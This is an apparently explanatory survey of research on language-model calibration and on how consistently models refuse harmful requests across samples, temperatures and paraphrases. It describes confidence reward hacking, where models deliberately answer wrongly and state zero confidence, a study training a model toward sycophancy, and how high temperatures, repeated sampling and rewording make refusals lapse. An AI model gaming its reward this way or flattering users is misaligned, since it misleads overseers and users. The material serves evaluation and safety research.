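Sharpening improves calibration if the model starts out underconfident. For example, if a model gave the likelier of two answers a probability of 70% but that answer were right 84% of the time, squaring and renormalizing the probabilities would raise the model's confidence in it to about 84%. The accuracy of a sampled answer would also rise, from 64% to 74%.

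In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped those with the same meaning and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Almost all base models, from the smallest to the largest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. When they wrote out their reasoning before answering mathematics problems, they became underconfident. The most common answer to a grade-school problem was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it.

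If such a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and each of four wrong answers 10% of the time, squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises its confidence in the right answer to 90%. The squaring here applies to each final answer's total probability, summed over all the solutions that lead to it. Raising the probabilities of complete solutions to a power can instead lower the model's confidence in the right answer, as in the voting experiments where one very likely wrong solution outweighed several right ones.

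### What training does to calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues also propose an explanation for why base models are calibrated. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answers to a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Lowering the probability of its top answers would reduce its prediction error on the training text, so ordinary training should already have made this correction. The argument applies only if the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing, so it can fail when the model reasons at length before answering.

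Training on rewards or preferences provides no such incentive. Nakkiran and colleagues found that assistant models were usually overconfident. In their comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one that had also gone through DPO.

Other studies attribute more of the miscalibration to instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning damaged calibration significantly and that later RLHF changed little. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1, and putting the question in the chat format added another 2.7 points of ECE. Instruction-tuned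 models have often had preference training too, which may explain part of the disagreement between studies.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO and checkable rewards raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Because ECE can fall just from a rise in accuracy, the paper also reports a positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only groups where confidence exceeds accuracy. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests.

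| Confidence from | Training | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | Before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues emphasize that PCE rose for token probabilities, but it fell for stated confidence. By their formula, PCE can't exceed ECE because it includes only some of the same terms, so the reported figures must use a different weighting, perhaps an average over the overconfident groups alone. AUROC changed more consistently, falling on both measures. After training, the model was right more often, but its confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were wrong.

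Their explanation fits the two-answer example. They prove that when a model is already overconfident and tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, the update that most improves accuracy works against the one that most improves calibration.

### Does entropy collapse cause overconfidence?

The fall in entropy during reinforcement learning might explain the change in calibration. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* tests the connection on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems without a KL penalty. The researchers repeated the training with different weights on the entropy term. They compared the distributions of average log-probability per token for right and wrong answers, but did not measure ECE.

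Before training, right answers generally had higher log-probabilities than wrong ones. GRPO raised the log-probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them, which the researchers interpret as overconfidence and worse calibration. The effect was strongest with an entropy weight of −0.001, which rewards low entropy, and grew progressively weaker with no entropy term, a bonus of 0.001 and a bonus of 0.002. Entropy collapse followed a similar order of severity.

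The researchers chose these weights themselves, so the changes in both entropy and the measure of confidence can be attributed to the entropy term in this setup. But the experiment covers only one model, one training set and four settings, and the entropy term may have affected confidence in ways other than through entropy. The paper describes only a "potential correlation".

The measure is also only a rough proxy for calibration. GRPO raised average accuracy on the mathematics tests from 20% to 44%, so some increase in confidence was justified. Mistakes can remain as easy to find when the gap between log-probabilities narrows. If the average log-probabilities for right and wrong answers move from −0.4 and −0.6 to −0.2 and −0.3, the gap halves, but right answers can still rank above wrong ones just as often.

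The weight of 0.002 looked best on this measure, but it also made entropy keep rising later in training. This is a warning sign, given how training with other large bonuses ended.

### Rewarding calibration directly

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that a correctness reward encourages a model to guess when it is uncertain, because a wrong guess scores no lower than an admission of ignorance. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward instead of the entropy. In its method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model writes an answer and then a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a Brier penalty of $(1-q)^2$ if the answer is right and $q^2$ if it is wrong.

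If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when $q = p$, so for any given answer the model does best by reporting its honest confidence. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. With honest confidence the reward is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

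In the two-answer example, giving the likelier answer with a stated confidence of 70% earns 0.49 on average. Giving the same answer with a stated confidence of 100% earns 0.40, and giving the other answer with an honest 30% earns 0.09. The best policy's choice of answer is therefore completely sharp, because it always gives the likelier one, but it still reports 70% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would not always have enough information to answer. The table also shows averages over six tests of other kinds.

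| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA, the task it trained on, though its accuracy was about one point lower than with the correctness reward. On mathematics, its ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the correctness reward, with almost the same accuracy. The correctness reward did not worsen ECE on HotpotQA, where accuracy rose sharply, but it did on the other tests, where accuracy hardly changed.

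Most of the benefit came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 even without writing an analysis. On unfamiliar tasks, though, the RLCR model's ECE was 0.21, which is high, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

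### How calibration rewards can fail

The reward needs its correctness part because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model can earn the maximum by giving an answer it is sure is wrong and stating zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, and show that the balance between the correctness reward and the Brier penalty also matters.

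Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer, minus a Brier penalty with weight $k$. If it is right with probability $p$ and honestly reports that confidence, its expected reward is $p - kp(1-p)$. At $k = 2$ this is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, so the model does better to answer wrongly on purpose and report zero confidence, which earns 0. This cannot happen when $k$ is at most 1. With a logarithmic penalty, $-\ln q$ for right answers and $-\ln(1-q)$ for wrong ones, where $q$ is the reported confidence, a deliberately wrong answer is the better choice when $p$ is below about 65%.

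The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training on a version of HotpotQA with missing sources. The harder questions lack more of the relevant sources.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
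| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model gave up mostly on hard questions, as the theory predicts, and sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. The same rewards had less effect on one set of mathematics problems and cut accuracy to almost zero on another. This is reward exploitation with good calibration as the proxy, and an evaluator who looked only at ECE would miss it.

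Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that all make honest confidence optimal but punish overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. The trained models mostly leaned toward overconfidence or underconfidence as intended. Developers could use such rewards where a confident mistake does much more harm than an unnecessary check.

Ma and colleagues found that RLCR lowered accuracy in their own tests. It averaged 56.5% on the five mathematics tests, compared with 60.4% for ordinary GRPO. The drop was larger on AIME 2024, from 40.0% to 32.8%. But GRPO averaged only 57.4% when the model also had to state its confidence, so that requirement may explain much of the average difference.

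DCPO rewards the reasoning tokens only for correctness and the confidence tokens only for calibration. The confidence target combines whether this answer was right with how many of the model's answers to the same problem were right. DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.128, while RLCR's ECE was 0.139.

DCPO penalizes the absolute distance from the target, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose that 70% of answers are right and the blend uses equal weights, so the target is 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. A model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones minimizes the penalty by always stating 85% confidence, even though only 70% of its answers are right. The theory of proper scoring therefore doesn't account for DCPO's good result in practice.

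### Confidence can collapse too

A model samples its stated confidence as text, so that confidence has its own distribution, which can be too sharp. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of answers and tended to give the same few high values whether the answer was right or wrong.

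Reinforcement learning has trouble correcting this because it learns only from confidence values that the model actually samples. If the model states value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the gradient on its raw score for that value is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating the value and $J$ is the average over all values. A value with a probability of 1% gets at most a hundredth of the push that its advantage would justify. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but the number of distinct values it used stayed low. The finished model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

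A fine-tuning stage called CalibSFT addresses this by broadening the distribution of confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. The model first answers each training question 50 times. Each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own correctness. The model then trains on an equal number of answers for each target value, but it learns the reasoning only from correct answers. The table shows the effect of adding CalibSFT before five methods that reward calibration.

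| Method | ECE, mathematics | ECE, general questions | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| ReDoubt | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| CoCA | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.32 → 0.17 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| C3RL | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.48 → 0.17 | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.62 → 0.63 |

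Every figure improved, and average accuracy rose by more than a point. Wang and colleagues say that AUROC did not improve during RLCR training, but the finished RLCR model scored 0.82 on mathematics, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model. RLCR therefore seems to have improved how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, even without the extra stage. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning also lowered ECE on mathematics to 0.14, the same as RLCR alone.

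*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains a model so that agreement among its sampled answers is a sign of accuracy. It doesn't use stated confidence, partly because a model may give different confidence figures for the same answer. The method samples several answers to each question and rewards correct answers for agreeing with the others and incorrect answers for disagreeing. This sharpens the model's output distribution on questions it gets right and broadens it where it makes mistakes.

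### After training toward sycophancy

A reward can also favor traits unrelated to accuracy, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to agree with wrong answers planted in its prompts. The model earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for contradicting, and earned up to half a point more for using words that expressed certainty.

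Sahoo then measured the model's token probabilities for the four options of 1,000 multiple-choice questions. ECE was 0.097 before training and 0.103 afterward, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). A control model fine-tuned on correct trivia answers scored 0.099. The experiment did not find a collapse, despite the paper's title.

It is a weak test of the danger, though. The training was short, and even before it, the model corrected two of the three planted answers that Sahoo sampled. The test also measured calibration on ordinary exam questions, so it could show whether the damage spread to them, but not whether the model is overconfident when a user suggests a wrong answer.

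Sahoo also recalibrated the models with matrix scaling, which adjusts the four log-probabilities with a full matrix instead of a single temperature. Unlike temperature, this can change which option ranks first, and it raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3 points. The sycophantic model's ECE fell to 0.042, compared with 0.037 for the control model and 0.060 for the original model. Because the sycophantic model ended up with a lower ECE than the original, its gap from the control doesn't support Sahoo's conclusion that there was lasting damage.

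### Sampling a stated distribution

Some tasks, such as simulating how people would respond to a survey, require a particular spread of answers. A model can describe the right distribution and still fail to sample from it. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to toss a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, and it gave "heads" a probability of 67.8%.

Changing the temperature cannot correct this, because the probability of heads would stay above 50% at any setting. Across 100 distributions of kinds that the model had not trained on, choosing the best temperature for each removed only 19% of the error.

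Rewarding the right distribution takes some care, because no single toss is correct. Giving every answer in a GRPO group the same score for how well the group matches the target teaches the model nothing, since GRPO subtracts the group average and leaves zero. Arabi and colleagues instead give answer $x_i$ the reward

$$A_i = 2\left(q(x_i) - \hat p_{-i}(x_i)\right)$$

where $q(x_i)$ is the target probability of that outcome and $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is its share among the other answers in the group. If 43 of 64 tosses come up heads, each head gets −1.32 and each tail gets +1.36. On average, the reward pushes down outcomes that are too common and pushes up those that are too rare, until the samples match the target.

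The table gives results on the 100 unfamiliar distributions. The error is the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the target and sampled probabilities) minus the distance a perfect sampler would show by chance. The other columns give scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following.

| Method | Sampling error | Knowledge | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
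| Untrained model | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Reward for each outcome | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The reward greatly lowered the probability of heads for the 0.5% coin, but at 4.1% it was still eight times too high. On more practical tasks, Arabi and colleagues trained the model to draw colored balls from an urn and to answer opinion questions in the proportions stated for each country. This training removed 80% to 92% of the error on new prompts of the same kinds and 61% to 72% on book preferences, which it did not cover. When the prompts left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them, the error still fell by 56% to 69%. The training also lowered the model's score on the knowledge test by about two percentage points.

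## Refusal consistency on a single prompt

A simulated survey needs answers that vary between samples, but a decision about a dangerous request usually shouldn't vary. A consistent decision can still be wrong, whether the model refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one.

A majority vote among three samples is a simple way to sharpen a decision. It reduces a 2% rate of wrongly complying to 0.12%, but it raises a 60% rate to 65%. It has the same effect on a model that needlessly refuses a harmless request 60% of the time. With many more samples per vote, both of the models with 60% error rates would make the wrong decision almost every time.

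### Twenty answers to each prompt

The earlier example of a split decision comes from Larsen's study of four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larsen used 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds (numbers that fix the random draws) at each of four temperatures: 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged whether each of the 70,080 answers was a refusal, partial help or compliance.

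The study's safety stability index is the share of answers that agree with the most common decision:

$$\mathrm{SSI} = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of answers with decision $c$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. The earlier request for a copyrighted passage, which the model refused in 10 of 20 answers, scores 0.5. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if it scores below 0.8. The index does not depend on which decision is most common, so 20 compliant answers to a dangerous request score a perfect 1.

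| Model | Average index | Mixed decisions at temperature 0 | Mixed decisions at temperature 1 | Answers that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 4.9% | 12.6% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 5.1% | 23.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.938 | 12.0% | 18.4% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.938 | 9.2% | 22.8% | 81.3% |

The middle columns show the share of prompts on which the five seeds did not all give the same decision. Averaged over the models, this share rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1, while the index at a single temperature fell from 0.977 to 0.942. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts had mixed decisions across all 20 answers, and 7% to 12% were unstable.

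Gemma was the most consistent model but refused least often. It complied fully in about 7% of its answers, compared with about 1% for Qwen3. An evaluator who looked only at consistency would wrongly rank Gemma above Qwen3.

The share of prompts with mixed decisions also depends on the number of answers sampled per prompt. If each answer to a prompt has a 5% chance of departing from the usual decision, a set of five answers will be mixed 23% of the time and a set of 20 will be mixed 64% of the time. Evaluators therefore can't compare these shares between studies that sampled different numbers of answers per prompt.

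Greedy decoding should in theory give the same answer every time, but small rounding differences between runs on graphics processors can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. Llama gave the same greedy answer all five times for 73% of prompts, and Qwen2.5 did so for 18%. Most of the differences did not change whether the model refused.

### Unclear rules and inconsistent judges

Requests for copyrighted material were by far the least stable. Larsen identified 112 of them by keyword. Their average index was 0.57, 89% were unstable, and 46% of the answers complied. Hacking requests averaged 0.86 and self-harm requests averaged 0.99, though there were only 15 self-harm requests. This suggests that decisions vary most when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. The overall figures therefore depend heavily on how many such requests a test contains.

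Some of the measured instability comes from the judges. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the answers of two of the models. The judges agreed on 89% of labels, but mostly on clear refusals. Haiku labeled 2,915 answers as compliant and Llama labeled 1,955, but only 1,417 answers received that label from both. When Larsen kept only the answers on which the judges agreed, the share of prompts with mixed decisions fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This restriction may also have removed real variation, because judges are most likely to disagree about borderline answers.

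Haiku was sometimes inconsistent too, giving identical answers different labels. This happened on 9 of the 154 prompts for which Qwen2.5 had given five identical greedy answers, but on only 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama. Haiku ran at its default temperature of 1, so its own randomness probably contributed. Evaluators can reduce this inconsistency by running the judge at temperature zero and giving identical answers a single label.

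### How many samples does an evaluation need?

Many safety tests use one answer per prompt. Larsen checked how often a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B gives the same result as a majority vote over all its answers to the prompt. A single answer matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 but only 90.3% at temperature 1. With three answers, the figures rose to 99.7% and 94.8%. When the samples came from all four temperatures, agreement with the majority of 20 was 92.5% for one answer, 95.1% for three and 97.8% for ten.

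Larsen recommends one sample per prompt for greedy decoding, three at low temperature, more at higher temperatures, and ten when temperatures are mixed. These numbers may be slightly too low because each small sample was part of the larger set it was compared with.

These sample counts are far too low for finding rare lapses. If a model complies with a dangerous request 2% of the time, its majority decision is to refuse, and a single sample will match that decision 98% of the time. A single-sample test would therefore look very reliable but usually miss the compliant answers. An evaluator would need 149 samples of that prompt for a 95% chance of seeing a compliant answer. At 95% confidence, ten refusals in a row rule out only compliance rates above 26%, and 20 in a row rule out only those above 14%.

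### How rare lapses add up

Repeated sampling finds rare failures to refuse, just as best-of-n finds rare flaws. If each answer has a 2% chance of complying, the chance of at least one compliant answer among $n$ independent samples is $1 - 0.98^n$, which is 18% for ten samples and 87% for a hundred. This matters even if nobody is trying to get around the refusal, because a widely used service may receive the same request from many people.

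The formula applies to one prompt under fixed settings, and it can be badly wrong when applied to a rate averaged over many prompts. Suppose a model always complies with 2% of dangerous requests and never with the rest. Its average compliance rate is 2%, but drawing a hundred answers per prompt would still produce a compliant answer on only 2% of prompts.

Larsen's results suggest that compliance is concentrated in this way. In 454 of 3,504 combinations of model and prompt (13%), at least one of the 20 answers complied. In the median of these cases, the model complied about half the time. In many of them the model often wrongly complies, so reducing randomness may not help.

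### Preserving refusals at high temperature

A low temperature makes refusals more consistent, but it also reduces the variety that users may want in stories or brainstorming. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, propose a method that uses greedy decoding only for refusals. For each prompt, the software

1. starts writing an answer greedily,
2. checks after each token whether the text could still be one of the model's known refusal openings,
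3. discards the text as soon as it doesn't fit, and samples a new answer from the original prompt at high temperature, or
4. finishes and returns the greedy answer if the text continues to fit.

The discarded text does not affect the new answer, so prompts that pass the check get ordinary high-temperature samples. The check is usually short because refusals tend to start the same way. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals on one set of harmful requests, 87 began with "I'm sorry, but I". For prompts the model answers, the method increased the typical response time by 2% to 4%.

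Howard and colleagues tested seven open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmful. They drew ten samples per prompt at each of three temperatures and used a vote of three judge models to classify each answer as a refusal or not. In a check of 50 answers, the vote matched the majority of three human annotators on 45. The judges classified the other five as refusals, but most of the annotators did not.

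At a temperature of 2, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9% of the refusals that the models gave under greedy decoding, and the gate preserved 98.3%. The difference was larger over repeated samples. When the models answered each of these refused prompts ten times with ordinary sampling, 15% to 38% of the prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. The gate reduced this to between 2% and 12%. Most of the remaining lapses came from refusals whose openings were not on the list.

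These lapses in refusal were also concentrated in certain prompts. On harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, 6.2% of samples at temperature 2 were coherent non-refusals. If every prompt had the same risk, 47% of prompts would have at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. The actual share was 25%, measured on a slightly larger set that also included harmless requests.

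Classifiers that screen prompts before the model answers can preserve about as many refusals, but they often flag requests that the model would have answered. On one test set, a classifier sent 77% of such requests to greedy decoding, which removed the variety the high temperature was meant to provide. A second version of the gate reads the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt. For every model, these activations predicted with an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out prompts whether the greedy answer would be a refusal, so whether the model will refuse is largely predictable before it generates any text.

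### When the greedy decision is wrong

The gate uses the greedy decision as its standard, so Howard and colleagues acknowledge that it adds no protection when greedy decoding complies with a harmful request, and that it preserves needless refusals. They also scored answers against the test sets' labels. The table gives results for 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless plain requests from WildJailbreak. Ordinary sampling and the gate both used a temperature of 2, and incoherent answers count as failures.

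| Model | Harmful refused: greedy | Ordinary sampling | Gate | Harmless answered: greedy | Ordinary sampling | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 94.0% | 94.8% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 83.9% | 86.7% | 90.8% | 91.8% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.3% | 78.7% | 89.2% | 91.9% | 84.7% | 84.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 82.2% | 80.4% | 83.1% | 85.3% | 85.6% | 84.4% |
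| Gemma-4-E4B | 85.0% | 78.6% | 86.2% | 88.3% | 89.7% | 87.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.9% | 75.7% | 78.1% | 93.8% | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 71.9% | 75.7% | 94.2% | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Average | 81.2% | 77.5% | 82.1% | 91.2% | 90.6% | 89.3% |

On average, greedy decoding failed to refuse 19% of the harmful requests, and sampling at the high temperature raised that rate by less than four percentage points. Most of the missed refusals therefore also occur under greedy decoding, so making the model more consistent can't correct them. Not every missed refusal is dangerous, since a model can respond to a harmful request without giving harmful information.

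The gate refused slightly more often than greedy decoding because it gives a model two chances to refuse. If the software detects a refusal in the greedy response, it returns that response. Otherwise, it draws a new sample, which may also be a refusal. The extra chance to refuse also makes the model less helpful. Gemma-4-E4B answered 76.6% of the harmless requests from another test set, JailbreakBench, with ordinary sampling and 68.5% with the gate.

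Needless refusals are a larger problem on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. Gemma-4-E2B answered 78.4% of these under greedy decoding and 75.9% with the gate. A developer would have to retrain the model to correct its refusals under greedy decoding, perhaps by distillation from a teacher that handles such requests better.

Greedy decoding also may not match what a model usually does. Suppose a model starts with "Sorry" in 40% of samples and then refuses, and starts with "Sure" in 30% and "Here" in the other 30% and then complies. Greedy decoding always picks "Sorry" and refuses, although 60% of ordinary samples comply. The gate would change this model's usual decision from complying to refusing, which is an improvement if the request is dangerous but a mistake if it is harmless.

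### Does a higher temperature weaken refusals?

The two studies seem to disagree. Howard and colleagues found fewer refusals at a temperature of 2. In Larsen's study, compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1, the highest tested, even though decisions were least stable there. At that temperature, 3.0% of answers complied, while the study's label counts imply an average of about 6% over all four temperatures.

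Part of the explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Howard and colleagues' main measure covers only prompts that the model refuses under greedy decoding, so any changed decision is a lost refusal. Larsen counted all prompts, including those the model complies with under greedy decoding, where a higher temperature can produce a refusal or partial help instead. For example, suppose a model complies with 6% of prompts under greedy decoding. If a higher temperature changes a third of those decisions and makes the model comply with 1% of the other prompts, compliance falls to 4.9% even though the model has become less consistent.

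The same effect appears in Howard and colleagues' results. With ordinary sampling at a temperature of 2, the models no longer refused about 9% of the WildJailbreak requests they had refused under greedy decoding. But the share of harmful requests refused fell by only 3.7 percentage points, partly because the models refused some requests they had answered under greedy decoding.

The temperature ranges also differed, with Larsen testing only temperatures up to 1 and Howard and colleagues sampling only at 1 or above. At a temperature of 1, ordinary sampling still preserved between 94% and 99.7% of the refusals produced by greedy decoding, depending on the model and test set.

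Another difference is truncation, which prevents the software from sampling very unlikely tokens. Larsen did not use it, but Howard and colleagues did, to keep high-temperature text coherent. With its default truncation, Llama-3.1-8B wrote incoherent text in 70.5% of answers at a temperature of 1.5 and in almost all of them at 2, so they used a stricter method for this model. Truncation can make harmful answers more likely at high temperatures, because without it the model may be unable to write anything useful.

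Howard and colleagues also used an automatic check to keep incoherent text from counting as either a preserved refusal or a coherent non-refusal. Larsen had no such check, and suggests that less coherent answers may explain why compliance was lowest at temperature 1. An evaluator could test this by measuring coherence at each temperature and recording how often the model switches between refusing and complying, with separate results for prompts it refuses under greedy decoding and prompts it complies with.

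Both studies found that higher temperatures make refusals less consistent. Higher temperatures may also make models refuse fewer harmful requests, but the evidence for this comes from sampling with truncation at temperatures above 1, and the size of the effect varied greatly between models.

### Can users still set the temperature?

Users of the leading commercial models often can't change the temperature anymore. In 2025, Anthropic's API accepted any value from 0 to 1, with a warning that even 0 would not make answers fully deterministic. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* now tells developers to leave the setting out, and some values cause an error. According to the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), setting a temperature can also cause an error on the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts values other than the default.

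OpenAI's models differ in whether they accept a custom temperature. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's forum, a developer reports that requesting a temperature of 0.1 from GPT-5 nano produced an error because only the default value of 1 is allowed. *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, another thread there, lists GPT-5.2 as accepting a temperature when its reasoning effort is set to "none". According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support the "none" setting, so they probably don't accept a custom temperature either. APIYI, which resells access to the models, tells customers who switch to Astra through the older chat interface to remove the temperature from their requests.

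These restrictions prevent users from weakening refusals by raising the temperature, but they also prevent evaluators from using greedy decoding. Evaluators have to draw repeated samples to learn how consistently the restricted models refuse. Anyone who runs an open model can still choose its temperature and truncation, so its developer can't assume users will keep the settings used in safety tests.

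## Robustness across different prompts

Users choose their own wording and settings, and sampling one prompt repeatedly doesn't test whether the model would still refuse if the prompt were reworded. Lowering the temperature can make a model less consistent across wordings, because it can turn random differences between samples into fixed differences between prompts.

### Variation within and between prompts

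Score a refusal as 1 and any other answer as 0, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the model refuses wording $i$ of a request. If each answer $s$ comes from a randomly chosen wording, the law of total variance splits the variance of the scores into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathbb{E}_i\left[p_i(1-p_i)\right] + \mathrm{Var}_i(p_i)$$

The total variance in refusals across samples and wordings of a request has two parts. The first is the average variance among repeated samples of the same wording. The second is the variance of the refusal rate from one wording to another.

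Suppose a single token determines whether a model refuses a request, and the model refuses three paraphrases of that request with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The table shows how temperature affects these probabilities.

| Temperature | Refusal rates | Average | Variance within prompts | Variance between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67%, 55%, 45% | 56% | 0.239 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 80%, 60%, 40% | 60% | 0.213 | 0.027 |
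| 0.5 | 94%, 69%, 31% | 65% | 0.160 | 0.068 |
| 0 (greedy) | 100%, 100%, 0% | 67% | 0 | 0.222 |

Greedy decoding removes all the variance within prompts, but total variance only falls from 0.240 to 0.222 because almost all the randomness becomes systematic inconsistency between prompts. An evaluator who tested the first wording would see only refusals, while a user who used the third would get a compliant answer every time.

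Sharpening helps when the refusal rates for all wordings are on the same side of 50%. If the rates were 90%, 70% and 60%, the model would refuse all three under greedy decoding, which would remove the variance both between samples and between wordings.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the same effect for test questions. If a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the variance is 1/6 within questions and 1/12 between them. At temperature zero, the model always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, and the variance between questions triples to 1/4. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores.

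Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found this pattern in real data comparing pairs of models. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise came from differences between questions at a temperature of 0.2 and from random sampling at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. The data cover only tests with right and wrong answers, and different questions vary more than paraphrases of one question do.

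Evaluators need several samples per wording to separate the effect of wording from sampling noise. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that with one sample per prompt, any difference between prompts could be due to chance. Even ten samples per prompt exaggerate the differences unless the evaluator corrects for sampling noise. In the example at temperature 1, the refusal rates observed with ten samples would have an expected variance of 0.027 + 0.213/10 = 0.048, nearly twice the true variance between wordings.

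### Paraphrases in practice

In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) took 2,000 prompts from public tests of needless refusal and generated five paraphrases of each. After filtering, they gave each model the remaining prompts, roughly 10,000, at temperature zero.

A confusion score compares each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the same model accepted. It combines differences in the tokens' internal representations, the tokens' probabilities and how predictable each prompt was to the model. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B both refused 4.7% of the prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals exceeded the threshold for severe confusion, compared with 0.4% of Qwen3's.

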